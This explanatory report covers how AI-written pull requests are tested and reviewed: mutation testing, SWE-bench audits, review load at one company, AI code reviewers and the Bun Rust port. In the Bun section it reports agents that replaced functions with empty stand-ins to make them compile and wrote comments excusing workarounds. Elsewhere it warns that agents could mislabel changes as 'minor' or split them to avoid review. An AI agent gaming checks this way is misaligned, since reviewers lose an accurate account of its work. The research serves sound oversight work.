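A property-based test states a rule and lets a program generate the inputs. In the stack of five PRs, the basket page used the total before discounts and the checkout used the total after them. This test, written with the Python library Hypothesis, would probably expose the mismatch:

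```
@given(country=st.sampled_from(["DE", "IE"]),
       total=st.integers(0, 20000),
       voucher=st.integers(0, 2000))
def test_page_agrees_with_checkout(country, total, voucher):
    order = Order(country, total, voucher)   # amounts in cents
    assert page_promises_free(order) == (charge(order) == 0)
```

The two parts disagree when the basket reaches the threshold before the voucher is applied but not after. If baskets are spread evenly up to 200 euros and vouchers up to 20, this happens in about 5% of orders. The library tries 100 inputs by default, so at that rate the chance of generating at least one such order is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The real chance will differ somewhat because the library doesn't spread its inputs quite evenly. The person writing the test only has to include vouchers among the inputs, without recognizing them as a risk.

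The method catches a bug only if the bug breaks the rule. "A larger order never costs more to deliver" is true, but it holds whether the code uses `>` or `>=`, so testing it would not have caught the original bug.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would notice if the code were wrong. A tool makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them, and the score leaves out these equivalent mutants:

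mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

For the corrected delivery function, a tool might produce eight mutants:

| Mutant | First test to kill it |
|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `<` | Order of 80 euros |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Order of 80 euros |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Order of exactly 50 euros |
| `50` becomes `51` | Order of exactly 50 euros |
| `50` becomes `49` | Order of 49.99 euros |
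| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | Order of 49.99 euros |
| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | Order of 49.99 euros |
| The wording of the function's description changes | None (equivalent) |

The original test, which uses an 80-euro order, kills two of the seven non-equivalent mutants, for a score of 29%. Adding the test for exactly 50 euros, which fails before the fix and passes after it, raises the score to four of seven, or 57%. Even with both tests, CI would still pass if the shop delivered every order free. Adding the third test raises the score to 100%.

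Code with a perfect mutation score can still be wrong. The tool checks the tests against the code as written, so if both wrongly use the total before discounts, the tests can kill every mutant and still pass code that charges the wrong amount. A test can also kill a mutant by accident. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that a mutant that crashes with an unexpected error counts as killed, even though no assertion checked the result.

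The main practical obstacle to mutation testing is time. With 500 mutants and a test suite that takes two minutes, a full run takes almost 17 hours. For a PR, a team can mutate only the changed lines and run only the tests that execute them. Twenty mutants at ten seconds each take just over three minutes.

Agents do better on this measure than the counts of weak assertions would suggest. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), the mean mutation score was 0.752 for Claude's tests, 0.647 for Cursor's, 0.546 for Codex's and 0.566 for human-written tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on mutation testing and a separate rating of individual tests. AI agents did the rating and flagged only 12 tests in three projects as having critical flaws, which people confirmed. Neither result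 contradicts the mail example, because a reviewer has to judge individual tests, and some can be useless even when the average is good.

### Failed checks and merging

Projects often merge agent PRs without all checks passing. Cynthia and colleagues studied 6,819 merged agent PRs and grouped the developers behind them by how much they had contributed to the project, calling roughly the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral.

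| Checks when the PR was merged | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| None ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The columns don't add up to 100%, probably because checks can also end in other ways, such as cancellation. The gap between the groups may partly reflect the projects they work on, since a small project may have no CI. Some failures are trivial, such as a misplaced space that breaks a formatting rule. Still, barely half of even the core developers' merged PRs had a clean result, so an auditor can't assume that a merged change passed its tests.

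Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that each additional failed check in AIDev's 33,596 curated PRs was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. At that rate, a PR that would otherwise have a 75% chance of merging would have about a 65% chance with three failed checks. The number of failed checks is a rough measure because a single fault can make the same tests fail on Linux, Windows and macOS.

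Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected PRs and attributed only 99 to failed builds or tests. Another 228 closed without meaningful human attention. The causes vary by agent. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes 50 of Codex's 91 unmerged bug fixes to failed tests, while most of Devin's had gone inactive.

Adding tests seems to make little difference by itself to whether a PR is merged. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found largely similar merge rates for agent PRs with and without tests. Banik and colleagues found that, after adjusting for size, agent and other differences, the odds of merging were 1.28 times higher for PRs with several kinds of strong assertion than for those with weak ones. The unadjusted merge rate was lower for the PRs with strong assertions (59.7% against 72.6%),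 but these PRs were also much larger.

### Passing tests and being fit to merge

SWE-bench Verified grades agents by running tests they haven't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already pass and have to keep passing. The research organisation METR checked whether a patch that passes both kinds is good enough for the project.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

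On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the reported problem.

The agents had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what they can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The maintainers had no CI results and ignored whether a patch included its own tests. Both conditions made the review easier on the agents than a normal one.

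Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had often failed to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500). The audit didn't cover the other 362, so the share for the whole benchmark could be higher.

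In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One set of tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't give that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task didn't describe. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems at once. The benchmark task described only one of them but its tests covered all three, so an agent could fix the described problem and still fail.

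Maria's table of examples avoids the pylint problem because it lists only inputs and charges. If her tests also required a setting called `FREE_DELIVERY_THRESHOLD`, a correct fix that used another name would fail them.

OpenAI's audit also matters for METR's result, because METR counted every patch that failed the automatic tests as one that maintainers would reject. If some of those patches were correct, the real gap is smaller than 24 points. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems and found one case where the tests had wrongly rejected a patch. Correcting for that rate gave similar results. But 27 problems is a small sample, and wrongly rejected patches may be concentrated among the harder problems that OpenAI examined.

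OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have lenient tests that let an incomplete fix pass. Human reviewers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while an automated review found them in 4.1%.

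## Choosing what a person reads when changes outnumber reviewers

A good test record shortens a review, but somebody still has to read the record and the code. This gets harder when agents increase the number of PRs faster than teams add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how one software company coped, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026.

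### A target of twice as many PRs

The company sells an online platform for customer support. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity, measured in merged PRs per engineer, within twelve months. They could use Cursor and Claude Code without a spending limit. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its PRs as AI-authored, and the average active developer opened 44.3 PRs a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

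To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how each developer's monthly output changed after first using an AI tool, and compared that with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If an adopter's output rose by 50% while those coworkers' output rose by 20%, the estimated effect of AI would be a 25% increase (1.5/1.2). Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. At April 2026 levels of use, the preferred estimate is that output was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI.

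Developers chose when to start, so anyone who also changed their working habits that month would make AI look more effective than it was. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The cause hardly matters to reviewers, who had to handle the extra PRs either way.

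The median PR also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the average developer's monthly total rose from 5,246 lines to 12,505. This growth is evidence against developers having met the target by splitting the same work into more PRs, but it left reviewers with more PRs and more to read in each.

### Where the extra reviewing went

The company's number of PRs grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so the number of PRs per reviewer about doubled. The share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review fell from 39% to 21%.

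Those shares are fractions of a growing total, so they don't show whether people reviewed less. For every 100 PRs at the start, the company had 310 at the end:

| Kind of review | Share before | Share after | PRs before | PRs after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
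| Automated review (overlaps with the others) | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

This arithmetic assumes the shares and the volume start from the same period. He and colleagues measure volume against January to April 2025 but don't give an exact starting month for the shares, so the counts are rough.

By these figures, people commented on more PRs than before, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average increase per reviewer was only about 11%. This fits the finding that the median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, with the rest of the work going to silent approvals and AI reviewers.

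Public projects show a similar pattern. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28.3% of 33,707 agent PRs in AIDev merged within a minute of opening. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agent PRs had no recorded human review. Some developers had probably read the code in their own editor before opening the PR, which GitHub doesn't record.

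### Longer waits and flat reverts

AI-labelled PRs at the company took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other PRs by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The company chose which PRs to label, and the labelled ones may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

PRs that people reviewed substantively also took longer to merge. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of PRs went from first commit to merge. For all merged PRs, it peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For PRs with a substantive review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the growth in PRs. The company merged PRs faster overall because it sent a smaller share of them through careful review.

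Nothing visibly broke as a result. The share of PRs that were reverts fell slightly, and the merge rate stayed about the same. But the revert rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because a PR is reverted only after someone notices a fault and traces it to that PR. A second copy of the discount function can go unnoticed for months. The rate also looks lower than it is because this month's reverts mostly undo PRs from earlier months, when there were fewer. With volume growing by about 9% a month, a one-month delay lowers the apparent rate by about 8%.

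Developers may also repair a fault with a new PR instead of reverting the old one, especially when an agent can write the repair in minutes. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix PRs per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for PRs of all kinds. He et al. had no access to the company's bug reports, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

He and colleagues checked whether authors had to fix bugs after merging their own AI-labelled PRs. Within a week of merging one, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging a PR without the label. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, so most of the difference seems to reflect authors being busier overall. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out slower damage,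 such as code becoming harder to maintain.

### Later fixes in public projects

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues linked changes to their repairs more closely. For merged AIDev PRs from projects with at least 500 stars, they looked for a bug fix within 30 days that edited one of the same files. They then used a language model to check whether the later PR corrected the earlier one. When a person rechecked a sample, 90% of the pairs the model had accepted were genuine.

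They found a fix for 3.68% of agent PRs and 2.34% of human PRs over the same months. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the change. Part of the gap could also arise because developers with an agent at hand correct small faults they would otherwise have left alone, since the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agent PRs.

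This result is less reassuring than the company's, but the two don't flatly contradict each other. He and colleagues could link a fix only to the repository and the author, so they would miss a modest difference. The agents in the public projects also dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, while the company's developers were using newer models by 2026. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who also used AIDev, found no general excess of bug-introducing commits in agent PRs.

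Even a small difference adds up when volume grows. A team that merged 100 human PRs a month would expect about 2.3 fixes at these rates. If it merged 310 agent PRs instead, it would expect about 11.4, nearly five times as many, mostly because of the higher volume.

### Sorting changes by risk

He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which PRs may merge without a human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. At the company they studied, reviewers commented on about a fifth of PRs, and a team in that position can at least choose which PRs get reviewed.

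It could do so with a score from three parts, set here with illustrative weights that nobody has tested:

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Help texts | Ordinary pages | – | Prices, payments, personal data, CI settings |
| Size | Up to 50 changed lines | 51 to 200 | Over 200 | – |
| Reversibility | A revert undoes everything | A revert leaves some clean-up, such as refunds | – | Nobody can undo it, as with deleted data |

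The routing then works as follows:

1. The team lists its sensitive files in a place that agents can't edit.
2. When a PR opens, a script calculates the score from the diff. It ignores the description, because an agent could call any change "minor".
3. For stacked PRs, the script scores the combined diff. Otherwise an agent could get a large change past the reviewers in small pieces.
4. A total of 0 or 1 sends the PR down the automatic route, 2 or 3 means a light review, and 4 or more means a full one. Three points in any single row also mean a full review.
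5. Anyone can ask for a stricter review. Only a named person can choose a lighter one, and has to give a reason.

On the automatic route, a change must pass CI and an AI review, and the engineer who requested it is responsible for it. In a light review, a second person reads the description, the test record and any hunks the AI reviewer has marked. In a full review, that person reads every line and looks at the surrounding code.

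| Change | Files | Size | Reversibility | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the help text | 0 | 0 | 0 | Automatic |
| Show the remaining amount on the basket page, behind a switch (90 lines) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Light |
| Rename a function used on 200 lines of ordinary pages | 1 | 2 | 0 | Light |
| Change `>` to `>=` in the delivery charge | 3 | 0 | 1 | Full |
| Delete customers' orders after ten years | 3 | 0 | 3 | Full |

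The delivery fix gets a full review even though it changes one character. A change that short takes only minutes to read.

A team also has to check that the automatic route is safe, which it can do by fully reviewing a random sample of the route's PRs each month. If a reviewer finds no serious faults in 50 PRs, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 6%. This estimate uses a rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size to get a 95% upper limit. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 PRs with no serious faults. The automatic route also breaks the two-person rule in SLSA's level 4, so a company that claims that level can't use it on a protected branch.

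### Predicting which PRs will take the most work

Dao and colleagues used a statistical model to sort agent PRs by predicting which would end up in the top fifth for reviews and comments. Its inputs were available when a PR opened and included the numbers of added and deleted lines, the file types and the length of the description.

The model had a reported AUC of 0.96 when trained on earlier PRs and tested on later ones. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen PR that takes a lot of review effort above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5. The fifth of PRs with the highest scores included 69% of the high-effort ones, while a random fifth would include about 20%.

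The AUC dropped to 0.83 on projects the model hadn't seen, which is still useful. A model given only the number of changed lines scored 0.93 on later PRs but 0.65 on unseen projects. A team that adopts a model like the first should therefore train it on the team's own history before trusting that model's higher figure.

A larger problem is that the model predicts how much people will write about a PR, not how much harm the PR could do. If someone approves a 6,000-line PR without comment, it enters the training data as a PR that needed little review. If a team trained the model on its own silent approvals, the model would recommend more of them. The prediction can help a manager plan reviewers' time, but people who know what the software does have to write the list of sensitive files.

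Dao and colleagues suggest flagging agent PRs with more than 500 added lines, quickly rejecting complex ones without a plan, and closing any that are inactive for 14 days. Agents that included a plan abandoned their PRs less often after feedback. But the researchers detected plans by searching the description for words such as "plan:" or "steps:". Once a project rejects PRs that lack these words, agents will put them in every description, and the words will stop being informative.

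### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Most teams that let PRs skip human review rely on an AI reviewer instead. Copilot alone accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) is a public benchmark from GitHub for comparing such tools.

Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each tool reviews the same 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories. Tiny changes make up a smaller share of this set than of pull requests on GitHub in general. GitHub gathered possible faults from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis programs and AI models, and kept those that met its criteria. The main measure is recall, the share of these known faults that a tool finds. Precision is the share of a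 tool's comments that match a known fault. An AI judge can also give credit for valid comments on faults missing from the list. Tools aren't penalized for missing faults that no person or program found.

GitHub used the benchmark to build three versions of Copilot's reviewer. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives the results:

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
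|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers per PR | 4, with a vote | 3, plus one to check | 8, plus one to check |
| Issues caught, by GitHub's estimate | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Median time | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and catches 10 percentage points more. For a change to payment code, eight dollars is still less than the cost of half an hour of an engineer's time. GitHub sells these reviewers and ran the tests itself, so the figures need independent confirmation.

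A second benchmark, CRBugBench, has a firmer standard for what counts as a bug, because people had confirmed and fixed each one. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI reviewers to find each of its 1,000 bugs, drawn from 98 public repositories, in the PR that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

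The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second, or 71.9% overall. Five months earlier, Opus 4.6 scored 47.7%. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that named the bug and also made four worthless comments would score just as well.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1%. The study chose half its bugs from those people had caught, which fixed the first number at 50%. The second is the average of 100% for that half and 64.2% for the other. Neither number therefore measures how well people review, and no person in the study read an AI review.

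AI reviewers had trouble with the same kinds of change as people do. They found fewer bugs in larger diffs and in diffs that mixed code with tests or settings. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two very large private codebases, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff. A company with old, complicated code should expect less from these tools than the public scores suggest.

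AI reviews that missed the bug had usually opened the right file. Across all the AI reviews, 95.6% looked at the file with the bug and 80.2% commented on that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. Most of the tools' steps were reading and searching, and only 8% were running code.

### What people do with an AI review

In a light review, the person starts from the AI reviewer's findings. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people. The researchers planted 48 problems in small programs, from logic errors to misleading comments, and 29 professional developers wrote 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a list of all the planted problems that the researchers presented as AI-generated.

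| Starting point | Problems reported, mean | Planted problems found, median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% |
| Complete list | 9.6 | 100% |

The developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems than those who started without one, but they found no more of the planted problems. Most of the extra problems were minor. GPT-4 had pointed out 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers added few others. They kept 89% of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had marked. Across all the reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers who started without GPT-4's review.

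Nobody saved time, even with the complete list, because the developers had to check each comment against the code. Their confidence didn't rise either.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would find more of the planted problems, but it would still draw reviewers' attention to the lines it marks. If it finds 72% of the bugs and the reviewer reads only those lines, she will miss the other 28%. People may also check less as the tool becomes more reliable, although the experiment didn't test that. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted her own comments. This suits a full review, but a light review is quick because of the marked lines.

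### When writer and reviewer make the same mistake

A second check helps most when it fails on different changes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 28% of bugs independently, about 8% of bugs will get past both (0.28²). If they always miss the same bugs, the second reviewer catches nothing new.

AI reviewers seem to be closer to the second case. In CRBugBench, one run of GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge. Three independent runs would find about 96% between them (1 − 0.344³). When Yang and colleagues had another agent combine three runs, they found 68.0%. Some of the shortfall may be due to the combining agent discarding correct findings.

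Evidence that using different models helps is mixed. Yang and colleagues got 66.8% from three different models, slightly less than from three runs of the same one. The best of the three models found 70.0% alone. In GitHub's test on ReviewBench, two models from different companies caught 66.2% of critical bugs, against 61.3% for the best single-model setup at the same cost. That gain of about five points is worth having, but it is far less than independent reviewers would achieve.

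This is partly because all the reviewers read the same text. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the PR description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. An agent that writes a fluent description of the wrong behaviour can mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. A team could have the AI reviewer assess the diff against the original request before showing it the agent's explanation.

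Neither benchmark tests whether a model is worse at finding faults in its own code. Researchers could test this by having several models write patches, then review their own and each other's. The question is becoming practical because since August 2026 Copilot can automatically review pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent, according to GitHub (2026).

### Should people stop reading every line?

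Some engineers conclude that line-by-line human review is obsolete. John Bristowe calls it theatre and doubted that small diffs would save it. The case rests partly on what reviewers already do. If half of all PRs are approved without comment and a third get no human review, requiring a person to approve every change mostly produces sign-offs without review. It would be more honest to record which changes nobody read, so that an auditor could at least identify them.

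AI reviewers are also improving much faster than people can. Yang and colleagues found that people did comparatively worse than AI reviewers on severe bugs and reliability faults. The company that moved most of its reviewing to AI saw no rise in its revert rate. On this view, engineers should spend their time on plans, tests and the behaviour of the finished program.

The reply is that even the best AI reviewer missed 36% of the bugs that had got past people, which are the ones a company would most like it to find. People were better at spotting maintainability problems, which seldom lead to a revert. Tests aren't enough either. When METR had maintainers judge AI patches that passed the tests, roughly half would have been rejected. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, now a year old, could complete half of the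 tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but half of those that take about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Human review also spreads knowledge of the code and makes a second person responsible for it, and a team loses both if nobody reads the change.

Both arguments are stronger for some changes than for others. Requiring a person to read a spelling correction wastes attention that a price change needs. Similarly, Yang and colleagues think the evidence supports skipping human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and they want an accountable person to make the final decision on the rest. That would end line-by-line review for many PRs, and it would make review of the risky ones more thorough if reviewers spent the saved time on them. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, the median reviewer wrote no more commented reviews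 than before, even though a third of PRs no longer reached a person.

A company could test the automatic route by sending a random half of its low-risk PRs to a human reviewer and counting the later faults in each half. It would need about 5,300 PRs in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4% in the share that need a fix. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 PRs a month, so it could finish the trial in about three months if half of those PRs were low-risk. A trial of that size would provide little evidence about rare and expensive failures, which is a good reason to exclude payment code.

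## Changes too large to read line by line

Some changes are too large for anyone to read in full. The May 2026 port of Bun from one programming language to another added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, which is within SmartBear's recommended speed, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them, or more than a year of full-time work.

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser and has about 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is its creator's account of the port. Sumner isn't a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the port.

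### How one engineer divided the port

Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig had recurring memory errors. In Zig, the programmer decides when to release each piece of memory, and a program that releases memory twice or uses it after release may crash. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could make either of these errors. Sumner wanted a Rust translation that kept the structure of the old code as closely as possible and left improvements for later. He decided against porting Bun piece by piece because that would have needed temporary code to join the two languages.

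The work went through these stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each field in Bun's data structures needed its memory. Sumner read the results.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. They translated the rest. One agent wrote the code, two looked for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections.
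4. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, one package at a time.
5. They ran Bun's tests and fixed failures until CI passed on all six platforms.

About 50 of these workflows ran over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

When a mistake recurred, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Some agents got functions to compile by replacing them with empty stand-ins, and others wrote long comments to excuse workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within hours.

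### What people read and what the tests covered

Sumner followed the agents' output and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and Rust code. He also compared "a lot of the code" side by side, but doesn't say what fraction. According to *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), nobody else approved the PR. This outside analysis relied on AI agents, and one of its claims has already been withdrawn, so its details may be unreliable. If it is right on this point, the port would not meet the two-person rule in SLSA's level 4.

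The main evidence for the port was Bun's test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on either version of Bun. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner reports that the team did not skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed that the tests had run.

That doesn't rule out edited tests, and michaellady lists several edits made in the 48 hours before the merge. At least one had a good reason. The original test required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 nested tables, because the old parser ran out of space. The new version used less space and could read the file.

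Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, objects to relying on the tests at all. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million unreviewed lines. The question is fair, although Kelley had fallen out with Sumner and "unreviewed" is too strong. A port can be worthwhile if it introduces fewer bugs than it removes, and the Rust compiler checks for some of the memory errors that the tests missed. This only partly answers Kelley, because neither point addresses new mistakes that compile and that no test covers.

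### Faults that appeared after the merge

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the Bun team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner describes four:

| Code | Zig version | Rust version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check that also added a file to a list | Always added the file | Skipped the whole line in release builds | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
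| Text stored in pairs of bytes | Ignored an odd last byte | Crashed on it | Some text files crashed the program |
| Storage for long file names | Had room for 8.4 million | Had room for 270,272, because of a forgotten placeholder | Some large projects crashed |
| Colour codes in printed text | Handled them before inserting a package name | Handled them afterwards | "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

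Careful reading might have caught the placeholder, which a comment marked as temporary. The check that added a file is much harder to spot. Its lines are nearly identical in the two versions, so a reviewer would have to remember that Rust leaves this kind of check out of release builds.

The compiler's protection also has gaps. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as `unsafe`, which leaves part of the memory checking to them. A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become ordinary safe code. AI wrote the audit, but anyone can repeat the count with one command. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a report of a function that was marked safe but could leave the program pointing at memory it had already released.

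Bun also fixed 36 security problems in the week of the merge, according to *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). Some may have existed in the Zig version too. michaellady reports that the team dropped three automatic fixes from this batch, including one that would have introduced a memory error.

The project's main history contains little of this. According to michaellady, the team deleted the porting guide and its lists of known differences just before the merge, then squashed thousands of commits into one. A developer who bisects a fault from the port will end at a single commit of a million lines. Keeping the separate commits would have helped less than usual, because the code didn't compile for the first few days. The old Zig files are more useful, since each one shows what its Rust counterpart should do.

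### Why maintainers resisted much smaller changes

In November 2025, Joel Reymont submitted a PR of about 13,000 lines to the OCaml programming language project. It added information that lets a debugger connect a running program to its source code. Reymont wrote that he had "carefully shepherded AI over the course of several days" without writing any code himself. When someone asked about one of the AI's choices, he replied "Beats me" and said that he hadn't questioned it (quoted in joshua stein, 2025).

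The maintainers rejected the PR. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* attributes this to copyright, a lack of people to review it, and a poor fit with the project's practices. According to a remark from the PR discussion, quoted in the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, the hard part was finding an approach with "a reasonable maintenance burden". The maintainers would have to look after such a feature for years, even though an agent can write it in days.

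Node.js also runs JavaScript outside the browser, and the dispute there involved Matteo Collina, a member of its steering committee. Over Christmas 2025, he began using Claude Code to build a virtual file system, which lets a program use files held in memory as if they were on disk. On the blog of his company, Platformatic, he put the PR at almost 14,000 lines in 66 files, while InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) gives about 19,000 lines in 100 files.

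Fedor Indutny, a long-standing contributor, started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, asking the committee to vote against AI-assisted development. In a discussion of *Node.js needs a virtual file system*, he accepted that Collina had reviewed the code by hand, but argued that the PR violated the Developer Certificate of Origin. Other developers objected more to the PR's size. Node Weekly (2026) summarised Reddit comments as largely in favour of AI but against PRs of more than 10,000 lines. In May, InfoQ still described the file system as a proposal.

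| | Bun port | OCaml debugging | Node.js file system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | About 1,009,000 | About 13,000 | 14,000 to 19,000 |
| Prior agreement | The project's creator decided | None | Users had asked for the feature, but contributors disagreed about AI |
| Existing tests | Covered the behaviour to preserve | Couldn't cover a new feature | Couldn't cover a new feature |
| Who maintains it | The team that made the change | Maintainers who hadn't asked for it | The author and other contributors |
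| Outcome | Merged | Rejected | Still a proposal in May 2026 |

The Bun port was more than 50 times as large as the Node.js PR, so size alone doesn't explain the outcomes. The amount of human reading doesn't explain them either, because Collina reviewed his change and Sumner read only part of his. Bun had a working program and a large test suite to define the right result, and its own team would have to deal with any mistakes. Three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

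In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely adds that a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Developers can often also submit a new feature in parts. In the forum thread *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a maintainer who had closed a large AI-written PR invited its author to submit separate PRs that each did one thing.

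### Running the old and new versions on the same inputs

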